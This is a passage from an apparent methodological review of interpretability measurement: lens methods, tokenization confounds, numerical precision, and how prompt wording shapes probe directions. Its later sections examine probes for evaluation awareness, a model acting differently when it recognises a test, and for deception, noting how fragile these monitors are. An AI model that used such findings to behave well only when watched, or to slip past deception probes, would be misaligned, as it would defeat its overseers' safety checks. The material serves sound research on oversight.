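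A difference in scoring is a more likely explanation for Nadaf's results than the paper's conclusion that steering works through information the lens cannot read. A steered answer was correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens score counted only the answer's first token in the next position. The measurements also included the last of the model's 32 layers, where nothing is hidden from the lens. In Mistral, the lens showed the answer after steering in 92% of cases on a task about the colors of objects. This may simply be because Mistral gives its answer sooner, although Nadaf proposes that steering works by a different mechanism there.

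A tuned lens left 13 of 14 such gaps in place. Nadaf takes this to rule out differences in coordinates between layers as the cause, although the size of the correction varied about tenfold between families. But the lens's translators could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so they could not have corrected a rotation. When the task was to give a word's first letter in Gemma-2-9B, both lenses had the right letter in their top ten 8% of the time. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 91%, compared with 35% for a control with shuffled labels, so the activations contained information that the lenses did not recover.

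### Lenses for other architectures

If a model normalizes after each residual addition, an intermediate activation has not yet passed through the later layers' normalizations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapted the logit lens to such a model, a chess-playing transformer, by setting the later blocks' outputs to zero but keeping their normalizations, without the biases. The model chooses a move using its representations of all 64 squares, so the method also has to pass all of them to the output layer, not just one.

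Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix A with an average derivative, J. The method estimates how a small change in an activation affects the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, then averages these effects over a thousand prompts. Because the method does not fit J to the final prediction, its readings are less likely to skip ahead to that prediction. They are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

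Some of that noise seems to come from the method. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* treats normalization scales as constants when computing the derivatives and also changes how it handles MLP blocks. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens surfaced "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", and the original did so at layer 14.

Other architectures require further choices about what to hold fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The R-lens holds the router's weights fixed, so it ignores that a changed activation might reach different experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, also keeps a matrix instead of a vector at each position and mixes its parts between blocks. The R-lens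 also holds the mixing coefficients fixed.

The R-lens improved on the Jacobian lens most in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and not at all in the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. An early reading of "Japan" could reflect only an association with the word "sushi", so another test removed the lens directions for the intermediate answer on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens directions in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

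### Models that decide at different depths

Comparing two models at the same relative depth can create an apparent difference between them. Reblitz-Richardson studied how refusal changes when patching adds harmful content to a request or removes it, using an asymmetry score that is positive when adding has the larger effect. At layer 16, the score was +0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 in OLMo-3-7B, a difference of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.61). This appeared to show that removing harmful content could not reverse a refusal in Llama once it had formed.

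Layer 16 is halfway through both 32-layer models, but refusal was apparently determined before that layer in Llama and not in OLMo. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the patch at several depths, removing harmful content reduced refusal in Llama by 0.11 to 0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but had almost no effect at layer 16 (0.014). In OLMo, it still had a large effect at layer 16 (0.62). At layer 12, before refusal was determined in either model, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference shrank to 0.26.

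The remedy is to first locate each model's commitment point by applying the same patch at a range of layers and finding where it stops having a consistent effect on the outcome. The researcher then compares the models at layers before their commitment points. The report should give each layer's number and its position relative to the model's commitment point.

The evidence for this correction is suggestive. The paper gives no confidence interval for the remaining difference of 0.26, so it is unclear whether the models still differ. Two runs of the removal patch on Llama at layer 12 gave effects of 0.11 and 0.57, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. Layer 12 precedes commitment in both models but is probably closer to it in Llama. Comparing several layers before each commitment point would show whether the remaining difference depends on that distance.

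### Numerical precision and generation software

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to roughly two or three significant digits, compared with about seven in 32-bit arithmetic. The rounding errors seldom matter for an average over many activations, but they can greatly change generated text. A tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, so that the model picks a different token and the text diverges from there.

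*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of whether numerical precision changes a model's measured behavior. In each episode, the model answers a factual question, the user objects, and a second language model labels whether the first abandons its answer. The authors ran the same model at three precisions. The labels from the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, agreed with the 32-bit labels in 88.4% and 89.6% of episodes. Both figures were below the 95% they had required in advance, so they ran the whole study in 32-bit arithmetic.

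Rounding may not explain all of the disagreement. Float16 rounds eight times more finely than bfloat16, yet its agreement was only 1.2 percentage points higher. The grader may account for some of the rest, since it matched a human's labels only 81% of the time and its labels could change with small differences in wording. Repeating and regrading a 32-bit run would show how much disagreement occurs without any change in precision. Label changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the overall rate almost the same, but the study's main causal effect was a reduction of only 4.8 percentage points, so changes that don't cancel could matter.

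The software used for interventions caused a separate problem. To remove a direction during generation, researchers insert "hooks", pieces of code that modify the model's activations. With the hooked implementation, 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's episodes degenerated into repetitive loops. With ordinary batched generation, the same weights at the same precision produced loops in under 1% of episodes. Researchers who compared a hooked run with the direction removed to an ordinary baseline would have wrongly attributed the loops to the removal.

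Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by using the hooked implementation for both sides of every causal comparison. Each side had 94 looping episodes, so they conclude that the loops cannot have biased the result. Equal counts make bias less likely but do not exclude it, because different episodes may have looped on each side. The result for Llama stayed null whether or not they counted the affected episodes, which is stronger evidence against bias.

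An error in the code may produce no visible symptom. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four mistakes made while reimplementing the Jacobian lens, and every faulty version returned sensible-looking readings. One version, which recorded the vector entering a block instead of the one leaving it, still matched a published lens with a cosine of 0.96, while the corrected version reached 0.998. A cosine of 0.96 is weaker agreement than it appears, because the residual connection carries most of each vector through unchanged. Even a randomly initialized model had a cosine of 0.51 with the trained one, which fell to 0.008 after subtracting the part that passes straight through.

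Researchers should therefore compare a new implementation with a trusted one on the same model and inputs, after excluding any parts that would match automatically. They also need to know how much two correct runs differ. For the Olmo lenses, two separate samples of 25 prompts gave a cosine of 0.987, so a cosine of 0.96 was too low to be sampling variation.

### Repeating the measurement in another model

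A measurement should pass a positive control in every model where researchers use it. Aamir and Bin Adil used their procedure to distinguish conversations with a user objection from those without one, and it scored an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. This rules out a broken pipeline in any of them, but the control is easy to pass because the two kinds of conversation contain different text.

Repeating an evaluation on a model with a different architecture tests whether the method depends on the original one. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens scored 0 out of 11 at every setting tested. In the best configuration, the median rank of the target token was roughly 100 times worse than with the logit lens. An earlier attempt had seemed to succeed, but the readings consisted of commas, spaces and other common tokens, which the metric rewarded regardless of the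 prompt. The result means that good readings in one model family cannot be assumed in another, although one failed replication on an old, small model does not discredit the lens for larger ones.

Models with different names may not provide independent tests. The Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in Aamir and Bin Adil's study are pruned descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, so similar results in all three could reflect their shared origin. Unrelated models differ in training data, size and tokenizer as well as architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of one design choice. The best comparison is between models that differ in little besides that choice, such as the versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with and without normalization.

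## Results that depend on how text is split into tokens

A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are character strings from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually differs between model families. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer builds other words from shorter tokens. "Unbelievable" can be one token in one model and three in another ("un", "believ" and "able"). Llama 3 keeps 578 as one token, while Qwen 2 splits it into 5, 7 and 8. A model computes one activation per token at each layer, so the split determines where a researcher can measure and how much of a word or number the model has processed at that point.

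### Digits that seem to be missing

The tokenizer alone can make probes at the "=" in "347 + 231 =" recover all three digits of the answer in one model but only the first in another, so recovering more digits doesn't necessarily mean that a model plans further ahead. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) show this in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and separately varied whether the inputs and the answer were tokenized as whole numbers or single digits. They wrote all numbers backwards, units digit first, so that a carry only affects digits that come later.

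Linear probes at "=" recovered all three digits of the answer by the last layer in models that gave it as one token. In models that gave it digit by digit, the probes recovered only the units digit, and their accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. The input format made little difference. The training loss at "=" depends only on the next token, so computing the second digit early does not reduce a digit-by-digit model's loss there.

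With numbers in their usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from later digits, and the models computed some of those digits in advance. Probe accuracy for the second digit at "=" rose from 0.11 to 0.29 with split inputs and from 0.12 to 0.69 with whole inputs. The two models had the same output format, so the input format seems to matter in this setting.

A fairer comparison would probe each digit at the position where the model is about to produce it. Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models' tokenizers split numbers, and 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning it. How often this changed a conclusion is unknown.

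### Latents and probes that track a word

The current token is easy to identify from an activation because the residual stream starts as that token's embedding. A latent or probe can therefore depend mostly on which token is present, even if its label names a concept.

Sparse autoencoders are especially prone to this because they train on ordinary text, in which a few tokens are extremely common. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) fed GPT-2 each vocabulary token on its own and recorded which latents became active. They estimated that 35 to 45% of the latents in a public sparse autoencoder mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They then trained autoencoders with a lookup table that adds a learned vector for each token, leaving the latents to reconstruct what the context contributes. Fewer than 5% of the new latents responded strongly to any single token. A per-token lookup table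 is also a useful baseline for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which should reconstruct activations clearly better than the table.

Reasoning models often write "wait" before changing course, so a latent that detects this word can look like one that detects backtracking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Token Scale* that the word also appears in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance", and that a sentence about returning from a blocked route can express backtracking without it. When they removed such cue words, two token-level dictionaries detected under 5% of the backtracking. A dictionary trained on activations averaged over whole passages detected 66%, but its latents cannot show which word in a passage activated them.

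The opposite test inserts a latent's most activating tokens into text that contains no reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 45 to 90% of candidate reasoning latents responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The study included "weakly token-driven" latents and used each latent's strongest result across several ways of inserting the tokens, so the upper figure is generous.

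Words with several meanings allow a more direct comparison. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how similarly a model's MLP neurons respond to pairs of words, and calculated

word-form ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning).

A positive ratio means that sharing a word increases similarity more than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive in all nine models, and in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers. The paper claims that the effect is not merely inherited from the token embeddings, but the embeddings had a ratio of 0.71 to 0.88. By the paper's criterion, the ratio in the layers would have to exceed that baseline to support the claim. The results fit better with a model that starts from word identity and gradually adds meaning.

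Ait Hou and Hwa also found that 18 to 36% of the sparse autoencoder latents active on these words did not distinguish their meanings. One was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it was active on 47.5% of inputs and responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "church" and "kick". The label is clearly wrong. The paper's description of the latent as encoding word form is also doubtful, because a latent that responds to so many words does not identify any particular one.

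### Baselines and held-out words

A token-identity baseline for a probe predicts the label from the current token alone, for example by giving each word its most frequent label in the training data. For longer texts, the baseline can use averages of static embeddings. A control task with random labels does not replace this baseline. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports 88% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 54% on random labels, and concludes that word identity plays a minor role. That doesn't follow, because most words have one usual part of speech, so a lookup table might score almost as well as the probe.

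Another test is to train the probe on one set of words and evaluate it on a different set. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* with patterns such as ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. The two vocabularies shared no words, and each word was a single token. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, so word identity cannot explain their success there.

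Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for the identity of a visible token, which did worse in those same layers. They interpret this as a shift from words to abstract rules. But both kinds of probe used only what each layer added to the residual stream. A layer may add little about a token's identity because the stream already contains it, so showing that the model has discarded the word requires probing the whole stream.

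### Differences in length and final token

Researchers often use the activation at a text's last token to represent the whole text. If most positive reviews end in "!" and most negative ones in a period, a probe trained on that activation can classify the reviews from punctuation alone. Appending the same word to every review does not fully solve this, because attention can carry information about the punctuation to the new last token. Balancing the final punctuation across positive and negative reviews is safer.

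Averaging over tokens avoids relying on the last token, but the average can encode the text's length. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and near 0 elsewhere, its average is about 100 for a 10-token text and about 50 for a 20-token text.

Massive activations of this kind may explain a result that Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They estimated sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, then repeated the estimate on separate halves of the topics. For Yoruba texts in AfroLlama, the sentiment direction from averaged layer 2 activations was nearly identical to a direction that separated long messages from short ones (absolute cosine 0.997), even though the estimates from the two halves agreed closely (cosine 0.943). They therefore accept a layer only if the absolute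 cosine between the sentiment and length directions is below 0.15.

Matching token counts rules out length as an explanation, but the tokens may still differ in other ways. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder latents for the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script. Average token counts differed by one or two, and the difference in count did not predict how many latents the two versions shared (r = 0.055). The paper says this rules out tokenization as an explanation, but the comparison only tests length. Because the two scripts use different tokens for the same words, shared latents are better evidence of common meaning than they would be for two texts in one script.

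### Positions that do not match

Patching code often copies an activation from one position in a prompt to the same position in another. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the fourth token of "347 + 231 =" is the plus sign, ignoring spaces and start markers, while the fourth token of "47 + 231 =" is the 2. Patching position 4 from the first prompt into the second would replace a digit's activation with an operator's, and the resulting change in the answer could look like evidence about how the model stores numbers. If the tokenizer keeps numbers whole, both prompts have four tokens and the same code works.

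Researchers should print the tokens of both prompts before patching. They can match positions by role, such as "the last token of the first number", but the matched tokens may still be at different distances from the start. Prompts with equal token counts and the same role at each position avoid mismatches in both role and distance.

Counting token positions from the end of the prompt can also fail, even within one model family. Chat models wrap each message in a template of fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that the template used 10 tokens to introduce the model's reply in the two smaller models of a family and 14 in the two larger ones. The larger models' template also inserts an empty section for reasoning, so the last token before the reply has a different role in each group.

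### Template tokens read as content

Template tokens before the user's message have the same activations whatever the user writes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* while comparing methods for finding out what finetuning had changed in a model. One method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. By default, the software gave an AI agent the oracle's readings for positions 0 to 10 of 20 prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, those positions always contain the start of the same system prompt, so the agent would have received 20 copies of one reading of template tokens. Their agreement would have looked like strong evidence even though they amounted to a single observation.

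Blasi Núñez and colleagues switched to readings of the whole sequence. Another remedy is to exclude template positions and start at the first token of the user's message. In either case, checking for identical activations across prompts would expose the duplication. Template tokens after the message are harder to interpret because their activations depend on both the template and the message. Comparing them with the same positions after unrelated messages helps separate the two influences.

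### Words and languages with more tokens

Tokenizers usually split English words into fewer tokens than words in other languages. On a list of test words in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B's tokenizer averaged 1.39 tokens per word for English and 2.12 for German. At the first token of a split word, the model has not yet processed the rest, so *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the activation at the last token. Even there, attention first has to bring in information from the earlier tokens, so the word's meaning may appear at a later layer than it would for a single-token word.

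The logit lens can only show single tokens, so a model that has inferred "black hole" may give a reading of "black", which could equally come from "black coffee". To test whether the model or the lens is at fault, a researcher can force a different tokenization of the same string. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, took 500 words that were single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, such as "air" and "port". Combining the lens directions of the pieces, or using just the first, identified the original word at most 66.8% of the time. Using the model's later activations after it had processed both pieces identified the word 98.0 to 99.8% of the time, so the models had evidently assembled the words. These were common words, however, and the result may not extend to rare ones.

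The study of sentiment directions found a similar pattern across languages. In four models, English averaged about 1.14 tokens per word, Hausa 1.78 to 2.03 and Yoruba 2.57 to 2.95. The cosine between directions computed from separate halves of the data, measured at the final token, fell from 0.737–0.870 in English to 0.589–0.762 in Hausa and 0.101–0.399 in Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment above chance in all three languages, so the information was present even where the direction was unstable. Said and colleagues do not claim that tokenization caused the decline. With only three languages, the decline could also reflect differences in training data, grammar or the people who wrote the messages.

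Claims that models "think in English" often depend on which tokens a lens ranks highest. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the total probability of tokens in each script. For Norwegian Nynorsk targets, Latin script's share rose from layer 16, and English function words peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 before fading. For Russian and Chinese targets, the correct script's share rose only from layer 24. Latin script already had about 0.50 before layer 16, so a high share alone would have been weak evidence. But patching mostly gave the same onset layers, which makes an early default to English more credible than the lens results alone would.

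The language of the top token can also depend on the text used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations. On 39 of 80 prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, the top token was in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese with the Chinese lens. In Ministral-3-8B, the top token differed between the two lenses on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10% for two lenses fitted on the same language. Some languages also share tokens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports only whether tokens are English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

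### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Token numbers have no meaning outside their own vocabulary. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. When a script used LLaMA-2's token numbers for "yes" and "no" on a model with Mistral's vocabulary, it recorded "yes" for every question. Half the correct answers were "yes", so precision was 0.5, recall was 1 and the F1 score, which combines them, was a plausible 0.667. Checking the rate of "yes" answers would have exposed the error.

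Even with the right vocabulary, tokenizers differ in whether they attach a space or capital letter to an answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) considers five forms each of "true" and "false" and accepts only those that are single tokens in the model under study.

Restricting a comparison to tokens that all the models share can leave very few to compare. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), adding one model with a large non-Latin vocabulary reduced the number of shared strings from 3,471 to 152. Tokenizers also affect similarity scores. *TokenPrint* (2026), which looks for signs that one model descends from another, found that raw similarity is higher when models share a tokenizer, so scores for pairs that share one are not comparable with scores for pairs that don't.

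*TokSuite* (2025) isolates the tokenizer's effect by providing models that differ only in their tokenizer. Tokens shared by several vocabularies start training with the same embeddings. Results should be compared within each language. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), language accounted for 99.4% of the variance in how well models predicted text, so a pooled comparison would hide any effect of the 54 tokenizers. The effect was measurable within languages, and 16 of the tokenizers ranked first for at least one language.

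### When token dependence is the finding

It is an error for a result to depend on specific tokens only if the claim is about something other than those tokens. A search engine has to match exact words, and *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) argues that a search engine based on a sparse autoencoder needs latents specific to tokens such as "canada" and "february". The "canada" latent can accurately be called a latent for the word, but a claim that it represents Canadian culture would need evidence from texts that never use the word.

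*As a Language Model* (2026) found that applying the chat template makes a model use more disclaimers and less language about experience when it describes itself. Without the template, adding a fixed direction to the activations reproduced the increase in disclaimers. A study of how models describe themselves should therefore test them with and without the template.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models finetuned to conceal a secret word, and translated the differences between their activations and those of the original models into text descriptions. The secret word appeared most reliably at template and system-prompt tokens before the user's message, so excluding template positions would have removed the strongest signal. Activations at these tokens are the same for every prompt, so the independent cases were the 20 finetuned models of each type, not the prompts. Comparing those models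 with each other also exposed false positives. In Qwen2.5-7B, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models whose secret was a different word.

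## Probe directions that follow prompt wording or a correlated attribute

A difference-of-means direction contains every average difference between its two sets of training texts, including differences that the researcher did not have in mind. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for good service in restaurant reviews, and most diners who praised the service also praised the food. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, let N be the same for food, and suppose the model's activations have the form

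h = Tu + Nv + noise,

where u and v are vectors of length 1. If N agrees with T in a fraction ρ of the reviews in each class, N averages ρ in the good-service reviews and 1 − ρ in the others. The difference of means is then

d = u + (2ρ − 1)v.

At ρ = 0.9, the "service" direction is u + 0.8v. Adding more reviews of the same kind would only make the estimate of this mixture more precise. A fitted probe also tends to use food, because food helps predict the labels.

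Food is a nuisance attribute here, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data. Prompt wording can be one too. If a researcher uses an instruction to put a model in some state, every example of that state contains the instruction, so the training data cannot separate the two.

### Thirty-six prompt pairs for one concept

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much prompt wording affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, so several groups have looked for this recognition in activations. They take the difference between mean activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use ("deployment").

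Noël wrote six evaluation prompts and six deployment prompts, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed the same task texts inside each. One evaluation prompt describes a trial in which human supervisors watch the transcripts. One deployment prompt describes an agent partway through a job, and another describes a private chat with an ordinary person. Contrasting the trial with either one captures the presence of supervision, but also how a trial differs from a job in progress or from casual conversation.

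When Noël built a direction twice from the same pair of prompts, using separate halves of the tasks, the two versions had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different prompt pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Checking stability by resampling the tasks would therefore have missed the dependence on wording.

About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all prompt pairs, 40% was specific to the evaluation prompt and 32% to the deployment prompt. The average cosine of 0.37 includes comparisons between directions that share a prompt. For directions that don't, these percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27. The common part may represent evaluation or something else that distinguishes the evaluation prompts, such as an official tone.

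### Apparent trends with model size

Two studies have conflicting results on whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that it does across 15 models. Manek (2026) found no consistent increase across 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. In the Gemma 2 family, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and in Qwen 2.5 it went up and down as size increased.

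Noël applied the 36 directions to four Qwen2.5 models and scored them on the 400 test items that both studies had used. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a direction that ranks the two classes backwards scores as high as one that ranks them correctly. The table shows three of the 36 results, all using the evaluation prompt about supervisors. The correlation is with the logarithm of the parameter count.

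| Deployment prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. With only four models, a single model can produce a strong correlation. In the private-chat row, for example, the three larger models have practically the same score, and the trend comes entirely from the smallest one.

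Noël checked whether the slopes were noise by computing them separately on two halves of the test items. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for each half having fewer items than the full test. The slopes therefore do not depend much on which items are in the test. But both halves used the same four models, so the check does not show that four other models of the same sizes would give the same slopes.

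The range also included both positive and negative values in two other model families, from −0.622 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 in OLMo-2. Most prompt pairs gave a positive trend, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, so larger models may tend to score higher. But a researcher who used only one prompt pair would have had about a one in three chance of reporting the opposite trend in Qwen3, and about one in six in OLMo-2.

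Noël's conclusion that wording caused the published disagreement goes further than the evidence. Both studies describe a contrastive set of 203 entries from the same earlier line of work, so they probably used the same questions. Differences in the models, chat templates or code are more likely explanations. Noël acknowledges that the two studies' slopes were never directly comparable, because the studies had only two model families in common and used different generations of each.

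Chaudhary and colleagues had also seen signs of this sensitivity. They tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B and got much higher scores with the default, which they attributed to the model's developers having optimized that template. They also left Qwen models out of the main analysis because their scores did not rise with size, and suggested that those models had seen benchmark questions in training. In Noël's data, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under exactly half of the prompt pairs, so that pattern alone is not evidence of contamination.

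Noël then reanalyzed the published results. The trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues remained after a correction for choosing the best of many layers, though its correlation fell from 0.600 to 0.561. The released files allowed no other correction, and this one does not address wording. The best layer was too unstable to support Manek's claim that it shifts with size. Noël also found two released score files whose axes may be swapped, and the sign of one published trend depends on which axis order is correct.

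### Why more prompts help and more test items do not

Noël analyzed these results with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s for psychological measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) introduces the method. The researcher names the objects to compare, here the models, and the facets, which are conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the prompt pairs and test items. The analysis estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from the objects, each facet, and their interactions.

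The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences between the objects, leaving out shifts that affect all objects equally. For k prompt pairs and n sets of test items, it is

Eρ² = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

M is the variance between the models' long-run average scores. P is the variance that arises because models respond differently to different prompt pairs, I is the corresponding variance for item sets, and R is the remaining variance. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80.

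Suppose one prompt pair raises model A's score by 0.05 and lowers model B's by 0.05. Every test item scored with that pair has the same error, so 10,000 items would give a very precise estimate of a difference that is off by 0.10. Increasing n in the formula doesn't change P/k. Other prompt pairs have different errors, which cancel when averaged over many pairs.

Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the coefficient for one prompt pair and one set of items was 0.018. With M as the unit, the reported figures imply that P is about 46 and I about 3.4. Unlimited test items would therefore raise the coefficient only to 1/47, or 0.021. Unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.54 with the study's four sets of items. By the formula, the coefficient can reach 0.80 with 14 or more sets of items and enough prompts, although Noël reports that no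 number of prompts would achieve this.

The coefficient also falls when the models being compared are alike, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the measurement is imprecise. Averaged over all prompt pairs, the four Qwen2.5 models differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published scores. If models really differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would be enough. Using the components estimated from OLMo-2, the number needed was similar, at ten. All these estimates are rough because they rest on four models each, and the coefficient varied from 0.012 to 0.263 between model families. The prompts in a 6 × 6 design are also deliberately varied, so the size of the prompt effect partly reflects how Noël wrote them.

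Analysis choices that papers leave unstated can also change results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to average over, which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. As an additional facet, the version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, the encoding of line breaks alone reversed the sign of a main result.

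A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Kishore simulated language models grading students' texts and built in a preference for longer ones. Averaging over four prompts and three models gave a reliability coefficient of 0.93 and good agreement with simulated human graders. Neither result showed the preference. The reliability calculation counts a bias that is present under every prompt as a real difference between the texts.

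### Prompt choice in deception probes

Prompt wording also strongly affects how well deception probes perform. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. Each training example combined a factual statement with a system prompt telling the model to be honest or deceptive, and the probe had to predict which prompt the model had received. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the statements, the layer and the tokens used. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance on separate deception datasets, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

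Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the same statements appear under both prompts, so only the prompt differs and the statements' content largely cancels in the contrast. The prompt pair would therefore have the largest effect whether the probe had learned intent or something more superficial about the instruction. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. In Gemma, the team used only layers 20, 25 and 31, while its prompts ranged from white lies to forgery and included controls about jokes and role-play.

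Other evidence in the paper better supports the intent reading. The team generated a test set for each of 16 kinds of deception, using wording that differed from the training prompts. The probe trained on the matching kind ranked among the top three for its own test set in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one dataset about known facts, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results inflates such gains, but the same probe was usually best on both halves of that dataset.

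### Scores that a meaningless direction can reach

The 400 items used to score evaluation awareness are synthetic multiple-choice questions for the evaluation class and real user requests for the deployment class, so the classes also differ in format and source. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone that separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for one class and "write" for the other. Any direction that tracks prompt format can therefore score well on this test.

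To find out how much of a published score a direction could reach without any information about evaluation, Noël permuted the labels in the contrastive set. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations for the two versions of question i. The real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The meaningless direction is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Everything else in the procedure stays the same, including the choice of the best layer.

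Directions of this kind reached 70 to 116% of Manek's published scores for four Qwen models under two prompt formats. They exceed an AUROC of 0.5 because the score ignores the sign and uses the best layer, and because the two classes of test items differ along many directions at once. No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the floor set by these directions with both formats. One model reached that margin with only the first format, and two others did with only the second. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the floor for both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

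The real direction could carry information about evaluation and still score below the floor, because scores on these test items depend so heavily on format that the information might not be detectable. A low score would be evidence against the direction only if the test items were replaced with evaluation and deployment prompts that share the same format.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

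The word count for product reviews was an example of a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words but not the activations. For a fair comparison, it should have the same training labels and data split as the probe.

Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels is a much weaker test than comparing it with a word-count classifier. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% for a probe with shuffled labels and 54.6% for a word-count classifier. The model's internal processing therefore accounts for at most about 9 points of the probe's 53-point lead over the shuffled-label probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits a probe only with its margin over the stronger of two baselines, a word-count classifier and always guessing the most common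 class.

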